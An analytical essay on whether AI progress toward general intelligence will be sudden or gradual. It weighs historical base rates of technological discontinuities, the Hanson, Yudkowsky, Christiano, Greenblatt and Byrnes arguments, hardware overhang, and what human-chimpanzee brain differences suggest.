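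The researchers measured a jump by comparing each new record with what the earlier trend predicted. Suppose the last record, five years ago, was 600 units, the trend was two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would normally take 100 years but arrived in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers called discontinuities of at least 100 years "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to stand out from any plausible continuation.

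They found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, which came from 63 events. Only ten events produced one that was both large and robust:

| Event | Date | Measure | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 |
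| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | About 1,300 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | About 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
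| Yttrium barium copper oxide | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Several of these jumps mattered less than one would expect from their size. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) describes the *Great Eastern* as about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but the ship lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The Paris Gun fired a small shell and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

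Features of products, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. This may be because it is easier to make a large jump in a quality that few people have tried hard to improve. If so, a large jump in general intelligence is less likely, because the biggest technology companies are already spending enormous sums on it.

The survey's only AI trends are chess ratings and image-recognition accuracy. Neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years, even when the neural network AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest in 2012. But that contest had only two years of earlier results, so its trend is too short to prove much.

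### Choosing a base rate

The survey gives two base rates. On average, a trend had about a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a large, robust discontinuity, or about 2% over twenty years. But such discontinuities accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend, which implies that a technology passes about one level in seven during a jump. The second figure is more useful for judging whether AI will pass a particular level, such as human ability, in one large jump.

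Both figures are probably too high for an ordinary technology, given how AI Impacts chose its cases. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate check of 50 technologies, in which 12 looked like big discontinuities. If a third of those held up under closer study, four of the 50, or 8%, would have a large and robust discontinuity, compared with 32% of the trends in AI Impacts' sample. Even 8% may be too high, according to the essay. Grace nevertheless came to think that discontinuities were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

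She also noticed that discontinuities often coincide with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in that rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She cautions that this was a quick observation, but it suggests that a sudden gain in AI could begin a period of faster progress.

In early 2018, AI Impacts asked whether general AI was likely to be an exception to the rule that technologies rarely make large, sudden jumps. It considered eleven arguments for expecting such a jump and found none convincing, though it called the question open. At that time it had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years' progress and described the base rate as extremely low. The finished survey found fifteen events with a robust discontinuity of that size, so the base rate assumed in 2018 was somewhat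 too low.

One of the eleven is the argument for a simple core, which AI Impacts calls "one algorithm". The argument is that a simple technology takes few steps to discover, perhaps one, so if it is also valuable, each step should bring huge progress. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and since discontinuities are rare overall, they cannot be very common even among simple inventions. Anyone who thinks intelligence is simpler than all those inventions needs a strong reason, and AI Impacts knew of none.

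The strength of this reply depends on what share of new records came from simple inventions. In the survey, 1.4% of new records were large, robust discontinuities. If one record in five came from a simple invention, at most 7% of those inventions could have produced such a discontinuity. But if only one record in a hundred did, all of those inventions could have. AI Impacts did not sort its cases by whether the invention was simple. It says it would find the argument compelling if intelligence turned out to be unusually simple and simple inventions turned out to cause jumps.

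Among the ten large jumps, the superconductor is the closest to what Byrnes expects of AI. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductors that work above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a superconductor that worked near that limit in an unexpected class of ceramics, and a year later a related material worked at over 90 kelvin. The new approach overtook decades of gradual improvement almost at once, and the recipe for making the material was short. But the discovery improved a single physical property, while a new learning algorithm would have to improve thousands of skills.

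Some critics think that counting past cases is the wrong method altogether. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* gives the example of predicting whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity. According to the essay, the sensible approach is to work out what the explosion would do, and there is no good rule for adding a historical trend to that calculation. This is fair when the mechanism is well understood, as it is for a bomb. But researchers don't agree on how general intelligence works, so a forecaster who ignores base rates has to rely on a disputed theory, such as Byrnes's view of the cortex.

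In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson says that very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project are each rare, so a technology that meets all three conditions must be rarer still. Secrecy affects who benefits from a jump more than whether it happens. The other two conditions might well go together. A much better general learning algorithm would be a big advance because it improved so many abilities, so multiplying the two base rates would make it look less likely than it is.

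### Many small steps and one sudden bomb

The first nuclear bomb is an awkward case for Hanson because thousands of people solved thousands of problems to build it, and no single solution produced a nuclear explosion. There had never been one before July 1945, when the first test released as much energy as about 20,000 tonnes of TNT. Hanson counts nuclear weapons among the rare big innovations, but even a project made up entirely of small innovations can have a sudden result if nothing works until the last part is in place.

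Grace suggests several reasons for the jump: nuclear fission was a new source of energy, a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, and the United States spent about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, developing the bomb. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* adds that learning to produce enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the work, and that people are wrong to attribute the suddenness entirely to physics. One reader objected that this was an attempt to explain away a real discontinuity by choosing a convenient measure and period.

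Planes crossed a different kind of threshold. They had steadily gained speed and range since 1903, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they first did so in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the best liners. The record for crossing the ocean therefore jumped, even though planes had improved gradually.

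A technology that crosses a threshold is not necessarily more cost-effective than what came before. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons delivered more destruction per dollar than ordinary explosives. It argues that this is to be expected, because people who can see a large reward beyond a threshold will spend more and more to reach it, until the cost uses up much of the gain. This argument doesn't apply to thresholds that people don't foresee.

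The comparison with the bomb does not fit AI as a whole very well, because half a bomb has no yield, while language models were useful and earned billions of dollars long before they could do most human jobs. A threshold is more plausible for a particular task that requires several abilities at once, such as running a company without help. One small improvement might then supply the last missing ability, though earlier improvements would account for most of the progress.

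### How the 2008 forecasts turned out

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky fills about 700 pages and contains enough predictions for later readers to compare how well each did. The most thorough comparison, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), concludes that Hanson did slightly better.

Hanson did best on the question of how AI would improve. Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, and perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from human ability, whereas Hanson expected progress to require thousands of small ones. The review sides with Hanson, partly because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. Yudkowsky also estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a human. Hanson put more weight on compute and accumulated knowledge, and the compute that developers used for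 machine learning doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020. He was also right that AI projects would settle on similar designs and benefit from one another's improvements.

Yudkowsky clearly won his argument with Hanson about Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades typing facts and rules about the world into a database. Hanson thought Cyc was promising, while Yudkowsky thought it understood almost nothing about the real world and that replacing its English words with random symbols would make this obvious. Cyc eventually contained 25 million statements, but language models have surpassed it at nearly everything. The result bears on the wider debate about intelligence because Cyc was an attempt to build a mind by hand from many parts.

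Readers disputed some of the other scores. One pointed out that two language models cannot directly exchange what they have learned, and would have given that point to Yudkowsky. Another thought Yudkowsky was clearly ahead on very general designs and on how soon powerful AI would arrive, and Hanson on compute and the need for huge investment. Yudkowsky has since said that Hanson did not expect anything like GPT-3 to exist, but the review found that Yudkowsky had not clearly predicted it either. The review also found no record of an argument he remembered making, that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex".

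Hanson's record on timing is much worse. In 2019 he still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, because he trusted researchers' accounts of how far their fields had come in twenty years and assumed progress would continue at a similar pace. Seven years later, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of a language model. Hanson's mistake counts mainly against the assumption of a steady pace. Many small advances can still arrive quickly if enough people, money and computers are devoted to them.

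### One general model with many learned skills

Language models also fit badly with Hanson's claim that useful tools are mostly specific. A single network can translate, write software and answer legal questions without a separately designed module for each. Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who argued that training one system to do a whole task works better than dividing the task into designed stages, as it had in computer vision and language processing. Hanson answered that the best learning systems already had a lot of structure and that broader ones would need far more. The basic program for a language model has stayed short, so Shah's view has been more accurate on this point.

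Hanson may still be right that a mind has many parts. A trained model's hundreds of billions of weights could hold a vast number of specific skills. But the model learned those skills from data, without its designers having to invent each one. A better learning algorithm could improve many of them at once, as extra compute already does, so even 100,000 parts would not prevent a large jump.

How strongly this counts against Hanson depends on how much separate effort each skill requires. *AI in 2025* (2025) concluded that models had improved that year at some things their developers explicitly trained them for, such as coding and reading images, but not hugely at everything else. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial spreadsheets. This is much closer to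 Hanson's picture, in which general ability grows as developers add one skill after another. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later also fits, since mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to train for because a computer can check the work.

The same essay points out that this separate preparation would be pointless if models could learn on the job as people do. An algorithm that let them do so could produce a large jump even if intelligence has as many parts as Hanson thinks.

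## The view that weaker versions come first

By 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had taken over Hanson's side of the argument with Yudkowsky. Christiano's case depends much less than Hanson's on how complicated intelligence is. He expects that when many people are looking for an advance, somebody will build a cheaper and worse version first, and people will already be using it when the good version arrives.

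Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), which summarizes his longer essay *Takeoff speeds*, reduces the argument to two claims: it is easier to build a worse version of something, and a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as big an impact. He thinks history supports this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also argues that if a company can raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because that would have brought six months of enormous profits.

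Christiano turned this into a forecast that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now grows 2.8% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, nearly seven times as fast, so the usual name for this scenario, "slow takeoff", is misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model of AI progress by Tom Davidson, who expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, with no sudden jump on the way.

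Christiano is not certain of his forecast either. In 2021 he gave about a 30% chance that a one-year doubling would happen without a four-year doubling before it.

### A simple idea can start out useless

Christiano doubts that AGI depends on a secret ingredient, because single key insights have contributed relatively little to AI's past successes, but his argument could hold even if one were discovered. In *Takeoff speeds* he says that people could probably already build an AI that would learn on its own and reach any level of ability, given enough time. He thinks nobody bothers because it would be extremely slow. If he is right, a simple core of intelligence could already be known and still be useless until years of work had made it efficient. The cut-down version of AIXI that learned tic-tac-toe is a small example of a very general method that first worked in a weak form.

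In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky grants that every invention has precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but they did not build a slower aeroplane first.

These examples are weaker evidence against Christiano's view than they seem, because his view requires only that an ability's impact start small, even if the ability itself appears suddenly. The Wright brothers' first powered flight, in 1903, lasted 12 seconds. In 2010, more than a year after Bitcoin started, a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. In both cases, the first working version was poor and took years to have much effect on the world.

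Yudkowsky's argument about regulation is harder to answer. He points out that flawless machine translation would not remove most barriers to international trade, and that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would save little time, because approval and manufacturing take far longer. Weaker AI could therefore exist for years without adding much to economic growth. He also expects laboratory prototypes to be well ahead of commercial products. This makes economic growth a poor warning sign of more capable AI, but it leaves open whether the abilities themselves arrive gradually.

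### Two surprises at the same time

Many people expect progress to speed up greatly once AI can do much of the work of AI research. Some of them also expect a secret ingredient to cause an unprecedented jump at about the same time, with no weaker predecessors. In the discussion around the 2021 exchange, the researcher Carl Shulman called this a "separate, additional miracle", because a reason to expect faster research is not a reason to expect the ingredient.

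As a made-up example, suppose someone will find the ingredient within the next 60 years, with an equal chance in each year, and the period of rapid progress lasts for three of those years. The chance that the discovery falls within that period is 5%.

Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that there is only one surprise. He argued that general intelligence is a single invention, and that an AI able to reason about the physical world as scientists do could also do AI research, so the ingredient would itself start the period of rapid progress. Another participant answered that Shulman's point makes sense if scaling up existing methods is the most direct route to AGI, because a new kind of thinking would then have to be discovered just as the old methods were succeeding anyway. The performance of language models since 2021 supports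 the assumption that scaling is the most direct route. They now contribute to research in mathematics, although no one has found an ingredient of the kind Bensinger had in mind.

But the two events are not independent. If research went ten times as fast during the three years in the example, it would make as much progress as in 30 ordinary years, and the chance of finding the ingredient in that period would rise from 5% to 50%. Shulman's point is therefore weaker against a secret ingredient that AI systems help to find than against one that people find by luck.

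### The first version needs a bigger computer

In his replies to *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt puts the weaker-versions view in terms of compute and applies it to a brain-like algorithm as well as to language models. He argues that the researchers who first get such an algorithm working will not know the most efficient way to run it, so it will first be useful to whoever has the most compute. He expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

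He imagines a stage at which the new method already beats top experts at some tasks but needs a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match them overall. One reply to Byrnes's essay puts a lifetime's computation at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. A thousand times that is $200 million, which a large AI company could afford but a small team could not. If efficiency then improved threefold a year, the method would take more than six years to match the brain's efficiency, and during that time it would be expensive, useful and well known.

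Greenblatt gives only about a 3% chance to something close to Byrnes's scenario. In that scenario, a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He considers less extreme jumps more likely. He puts the chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress at perhaps 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and at about 20% at any point before AI becomes vastly superhuman. He equates two years of progress with a roughly 400-fold increase in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A single algorithm that supplied the whole increase would be worth about five and a half years of algorithmic progress, if efficiency triples each year.

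### What would slow a new approach down

Byrnes expected an objection like this. AI has advantages over people, such as speed, size and easy copying, and developers could use them early to make up for a system's weaknesses. Human-level AI would then already be using those advantages, leaving less room for a sudden improvement afterwards. Byrnes answers that this may be true of any one advantage but cannot be true of all of them. He argues that gradual progress would require a bottleneck that lets the new approach do impressive things yet keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot see what that bottleneck could be.

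Greenblatt suggests that the weaker versions might be inefficient ones. Another commenter suggests that the brain might depend on, say, 20 separate innovations, each hard to work out. Evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful, so an AI with only some of the innovations should already work, perhaps at enormous cost or at the level of an unskilled worker. A third commenter points out that engineers who copy a finished design needn't follow the order in which it developed. Inventors improved the steam engine gradually, but somebody who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place.

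Byrnes accepts that early versions of the new approach would be poor. He measures the jump only from the point when the approach does impressive things that language models can't, and he thinks the work will be nearly finished by then. This reply gets stronger as language models improve. A mediocre general learner would have been a sensation in 2012, but now it would have to compete with systems that help to prove famous conjectures, and few people would pay for it. Weaker versions could come first, as Christiano says, and have almost no impact because better systems are already on sale. The eventual jump would also be smaller than the same discovery would have caused in 2012, because it would start from a higher level.

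Greenblatt expects developers to combine the weaker versions with language models, which would make those versions matter more. Byrnes is sceptical. He imagines a brain module that makes a person repeat whatever she hears others say in the same situation, and thinks it would hinder understanding. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from others' example, and that a machine could do so from far more data. Developers have already combined methods in this way, building reasoning models by adding reinforcement learning to language models that had learned by imitation. A brain-like algorithm might not combine as easily, but companies would have strong reasons to try.

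Byrnes believes that researchers soon get close to the best an approach allows. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* loosely associates this belief with Christiano and contrasts it with the view that thousands of person-years of improvements add up to a huge difference. Their agreement is surprising but makes sense, because if competition leaves few easy gains unused, progress within an approach should be steady, and a completely new approach should also mature quickly. Byrnes adds that researchers could test ideas for the algorithm he expects much faster than they can with language models.

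Greenblatt's position holds only if the new approach also needs a long series of improvements. His precedent is the long development of language models, but much of that time went into building larger computers, which now exist.

### Simple ideas that people found late

Christiano's argument assumes that people are looking for the advance and can recognise it. Byrnes's examples of late discoveries include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which is thickest where the batter tends to hit the ball. He also says that causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, remained confused for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

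The examples show that a simple, useful idea can be overlooked, but they are weaker evidence that such an idea works well from the start. The wheeled suitcase came very late, and a worse version still preceded the good one by 17 years. In 1970, Bernard Sadow applied for a patent on a suitcase that lay flat on four small wheels and that the owner pulled by a strap. Robert Plath, an airline pilot, designed the upright case with two wheels and a long handle in 1987.

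The number of people looking for an improvement also matters. Few engineers spent their careers on luggage, whereas AI companies spend billions of dollars on research. But most of that money goes into language models, so other ways of learning may get less attention than one would expect from the total.

### Starting where language models stop

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander treats this neglect as a reason to expect smooth progress. Companies have little incentive to risk money on a new paradigm, or basic approach, while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the alternatives they already knew about. He expects that one would work and progress would continue from where language models left off, most likely at the same pace as before.

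He also estimates how soon a new approach could arrive, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, if an approach has been the latest for a years, the chance that nothing replaces it in the next t years is:

a ÷ (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander does not claim that these estimates are very precise, but they mean a missing idea need not be decades away.

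His claim about the starting point is more convincing than his claim about the pace. A company will usually switch to a new method at about the time it starts to beat the old one, so the first widely used version should be only a little better. But some new methods change the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributes this to reasoning models.

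Alexander's argument is also in some tension with Christiano's. Christiano expects weaker versions to have an impact because many people are trying to build and sell them. If the big companies ignore other approaches until language models stop improving, a small group could make one of those approaches much more efficient before anybody tried it on a large computer.

### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is existing computing power that a new algorithm could use at once. It can make the jump in ability more sudden the later the algorithm is discovered. Suppose that a new algorithm needs 10²⁴ operations to reach human ability, and that the largest training run anyone can afford grows fourfold a year. If researchers find the algorithm when the limit is 10²² operations, reaching human ability takes another 3.3 years, and each year's model is a weaker version of the next. If they find it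 when the limit is 10²⁶, their first full-sized run can use a hundred times as much compute as human ability requires.

How far this surplus would take them depends on how much ability extra compute adds. Greenblatt, who discusses this in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), told Byrnes that once AI matches the best people, he expected each tenfold increase to add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. A hundredfold surplus would then add about 2.4 standard deviations. He can also imagine each tenfold increase adding 4 to 6, though he thinks this is unlikely. In that case, the same surplus would add 8 to 12.

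The transformer had no comparable overhang. Alexander points out that five years passed between its invention and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. A company that believed in a new approach in 2030 could supply enough compute almost immediately by reassigning chips from less valuable work. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AGIs at human speed, so the number of capable AI systems could jump along with their quality.

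An overhang builds up only if more compute doesn't lead researchers to the discovery. Researchers with larger computers can run more experiments, and can get results from an inefficient version of an algorithm that would have looked like a failure on a smaller machine. Greenblatt therefore expects advances to come first at a high level of compute, which would leave little overhang. Byrnes thinks the missing piece is an understanding of the brain, which extra chips may not provide. If the $200,000 estimate is roughly right, companies can already easily afford a lifetime's worth of computation, so either a large overhang exists now or no algorithm as efficient as the brain is easy to find.

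### What each side should expect to see

Christiano expects that in the years before a jump, weaker AI will already be changing the world and speeding up economic growth, and companies will be investing heavily. Greenblatt expects a new approach to appear first as an expensive system on a large cluster, or as an addition to language models.

Byrnes expects the new approach to remain obscure until less than two years before superintelligence. He compares it to probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that has enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but is ignored by most people. The new approach might make some money in robotics. Meanwhile, language models would be better, cheaper and far more common, but he does not expect them to double the world economy in four years. Yudkowsky also expects economic growth to stay close to its trend until the end.

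Greenblatt counts the huge investment in AI as evidence for gradual progress, because his view predicted it and the sudden view made almost no prediction about it. He thinks this favors gradual progress by about two to one, which would lower a 50% probability for the sudden view to 33%, and a 90% probability to about 82%. Byrnes can reply that the money went into a different kind of AI from the one he worries about.

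The early development of a new learning method would be more informative. If the method first outperformed language models on an enormous cluster and then took years to become cheap to run, that would support Greenblatt. If a small group outperformed them with ten chips and had a far better system within months, that would support Byrnes. The lack of any such method so far fits Byrnes's forecast, but it fits equally well with no such method existing.

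## What the difference between humans and chimpanzees shows

Nobody has found a learning method of the kind Byrnes expects, so there is no AI on which to test his forecast against Greenblatt's. Human evolution is the one past case in which general intelligence appears to have risen quickly, and people who expect a jump in AI often cite it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Humans and chimpanzees have very similar genes and separated only a few million years ago.
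2. So their brains can differ only slightly in design.
3. Humans have landed on the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable.
4. The difference in brains explains the difference in achievements.
5. So a small change in the design of a mind can bring a large gain in general intelligence, in AI as in apes.

AI Impacts found this argument weak but listed several facts about apes and brains that could change its view. For example, it wanted to know whether a single human is far better than a single ape at particular mental tasks, or whether most of the human advantage comes from sharing ideas.

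Step 3 is obviously true today, but it was much less true for most of human history. People with skeletons much like ours lived about 300,000 years ago, but everyone lived by hunting and gathering until farming began about 12,000 years ago. The most impressive results of whatever changed in the brain therefore came long after the change itself.

### How much the genomes differ

The familiar claim that humans and chimpanzees share about 99% of their DNA comes from lining up the stretches that match and counting the letters that differ. The original 2005 chimpanzee genome paper put the difference at 1.23%. *MUMmer4*, which describes a newer program for comparing genomes, gives 1.93%, partly because the program lined up more of the DNA.

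Both figures leave out DNA that has no clear counterpart in the other species. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) sequenced the genomes of six ape species almost completely and found that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome did not line up one-to-one with another (*Complete sequencing of ape genomes*). Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* gives a full difference of about 15% for humans and chimpanzees. But measured the same way, two chimpanzees can differ by up to 9%, so the 15% figure is a poor measure of how different the two species are. Much of the DNA that fails to line up is repetitive, and some of the mismatch comes from the limits of the software used to compare genomes.

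Human and chimpanzee proteins are even more similar. According to *Apparent differences between human and chimp proteomes are reduced*, 29% of the matched proteins are identical, and the rest differ in no more than 1% of their building blocks. Most of the genetic differences lie in DNA that does not code for proteins, some of which controls when and where genes are active.

The 1.23% difference comes to about 30 million of the 2.4 billion DNA letters that the 2005 paper compared, and roughly half of those changes would have happened in the human lineage. If they were spread evenly, about 1.2 million would fall in the 8% or so of the genome that natural selection preserves. The true number is lower because selection removes harmful changes, and most of the rest probably don't affect the brain, but that still leaves room for thousands that do.

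There was also time for many genetic changes after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Yoo and colleagues date the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, and six million years is about 240,000 generations of 25 years. Yudkowsky gives the standard formulas for how fast a useful mutation spreads. A mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by a fraction s in a population of N has a chance of about 2s of becoming universal, which takes about 2 ln N ÷ s generations. With a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, a mutation has a 6% chance of becoming universal, and doing so takes about 875 generations. About 270 such mutations could have spread one after another in the time available, and many independent mutations can spread at once.

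Step 1 is therefore true, but step 2 doesn't follow from it. The genome comparison is consistent with either one decisive change between chimpanzees and humans or the many small ones Hanson would expect.

### A larger brain of the same kind

Anatomy gives step 2 better support. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the human brain is about three times the size of a great ape's, while Yudkowsky says it is four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated how many neurons it contains by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reported 86 billion, about as many as expected in a primate brain of that size. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that the split between the cortex and the rest of the brain is also normal for a primate.

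Primates pack their neurons unusually tightly. A rodent brain scaled up to 86 billion neurons, the human number, would weigh about 35 kilograms. But chimpanzees share this advantage, so it can't explain why humans are so much more intelligent than chimpanzees.

The prefrontal cortex, the brain region most often credited with human reasoning, is less exceptional than it once seemed. In the early twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann measured it at nearly 30% of the cortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) describes a more recent count, in which the region had about the same share of neurons in humans as in other primates.

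Herculano-Houzel suspects that intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), she, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, but only 5.6 billion of them were in the cortex. They estimate that chimpanzees have about 8 billion cortical neurons and gorillas and orangutans about 9 billion. The human average is about 16 billion.

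A twofold difference in cortical neurons is small compared with the difference in what humans and chimpanzees can do, and some animals have more of these neurons than humans. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that a pilot whale has 37 billion. Counts also vary widely between people. One study covered in *The uniqueness of the human brain* found between 7.2 and 14.4 billion, and the lowest figure is below the estimate for chimpanzees. These comparisons are rough because counting methods differ, but the number of neurons is unlikely to be the whole explanation for human intelligence.

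If a human brain is mainly an enlarged ape brain, then human evolution is evidence about adding computing power, but only weak evidence about new algorithms. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of ability, so no unused gain would be left to produce a jump. Developers have made much bigger increases than evolution did. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 117 times as many weights as GPT-2 had a year earlier. Weights and neurons aren't equivalent, but GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2, though clear, was much smaller than the one from chimpanzees to humans.

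### Genes that add neurons

Yoo and colleagues list several human-specific genes, including NOTCH2NL and ARHGAP11, that other researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex. Experiments on these genes are the closest we have to direct evidence of what a small genetic change can do to a brain.

ARHGAP11B is a partial copy of an older gene, and only humans have it. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues put it into the brains of mouse embryos. It increased the number of basal progenitors, dividing cells that produce many of the neurons in a human cortex, and some of the normally smooth mouse brains developed folds. A year later the group traced the effect to a single-letter change in the gene, from C to G, which gave the protein a new ending. Without this change, the gene did not increase the number of these cells. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put ARHGAP11B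 into marmosets, which are small monkeys. The fetuses had a larger, more folded cortex with more neurons in its upper layers. In 2021 Lei Xing and colleagues reported that mice raised to adulthood with the gene had more flexible memory.

In 2018, Ian Fiddes and colleagues deleted the NOTCH2NL genes from human stem cells and grew the cells into organoids, tiny pieces of brain-like tissue. The cells turned into neurons too early, and the organoids stayed smaller. The same year, Ikuo Suzuki and colleagues added one of the genes to human progenitor cells, which then kept dividing for longer and eventually produced more neurons.

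Research on the gene TKTL1 concerns a later and smaller difference, between living people and Neanderthals. Most people have a version of its protein that differs from the Neanderthal and ape version by one amino acid. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues found that the modern version increased the number of one type of progenitor cell in mouse and ferret embryos, while the older version did not. Human organoids edited to carry the older version produced fewer neurons. Roberto Herai and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that some living people carry the older version, so the change is unlikely to be essential to modern intelligence.

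A tiny genetic change can add billions of neurons because progenitors double in number each time they divide. One extra round of division is enough to turn 8 billion neurons into 16 billion. In AI, the equivalent would be editing the number that sets the size of a network. The edit takes seconds, but the larger network needs more computation, just as the larger brain needs more food. The experiments support the claim that a small genetic change can make a much bigger brain, but apart from the memory tests on mice, they didn't measure ability.

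### Why brains grew

Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms, and he sees the growth of the brain as a sign of this. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. A mutation might let it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would then favour a slightly smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms made additional neurons more worthwhile. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people sometimes buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

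A simple model shows when this works. Let n be the number of neurons, a the amount of useful thinking each one does, c its cost in energy, and v the value of thinking for survival and reproduction. If the benefit grows with the square root of total thinking, selection favours the brain size that maximises:

v√(an) − cn

The best brain size is n = av² ÷ 4c², so doubling the algorithm's efficiency, a, doubles the best size. But if the benefit grows only with the logarithm of total thinking, the best size is n = v ÷ c, which doesn't depend on a, so a better algorithm makes the animal cleverer without making its brain larger. If the benefit levels off even faster, a better algorithm makes the brain smaller.

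The growth of the brain therefore suggests that thinking kept benefiting human ancestors. It doesn't show that algorithms improved, because the brain also grows in both formulas if neurons become easier to supply with energy or thinking becomes more valuable. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that great apes can't get enough energy to support more neurons, and that human ancestors escaped this limit, perhaps by cooking their food. Language and toolmaking could also have made thinking more valuable.

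Yudkowsky also credits algorithms because the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection. If a scaled-up ape brain were enough to make a human, he thinks it would have evolved much sooner. This assumes that earlier apes could have eaten enough to support such a brain, but according to the energy explanation they could not. His stronger argument is that brain size did not increase a hundredfold between early hominids and humans. That counts against any theory in which each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

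He also sees no sign that improvements became harder to find. About 3.2 million years separate his chosen fossils of *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If progress had been slowing down, he argues, other species should have nearly caught up, just as millions of species are poisonous and no single one is far ahead of the rest. But humans did have close rivals. Neanderthals, whose brains may have been larger than ours, survived until about 40,000 years ago. The gap between humans and chimpanzees looks so wide today partly because the species in between died out.

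### Was language a one-time gain?

Even if better brains made the Moon landing possible, it took many people working together. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and much better at communicating. Yudkowsky compares dividing the credit among these causes to working out where an investor's profits came from. If the whole portfolio gained 20%, the more of that gain came from shares, the less came from bonds. He follows the argument through several rounds of objections.

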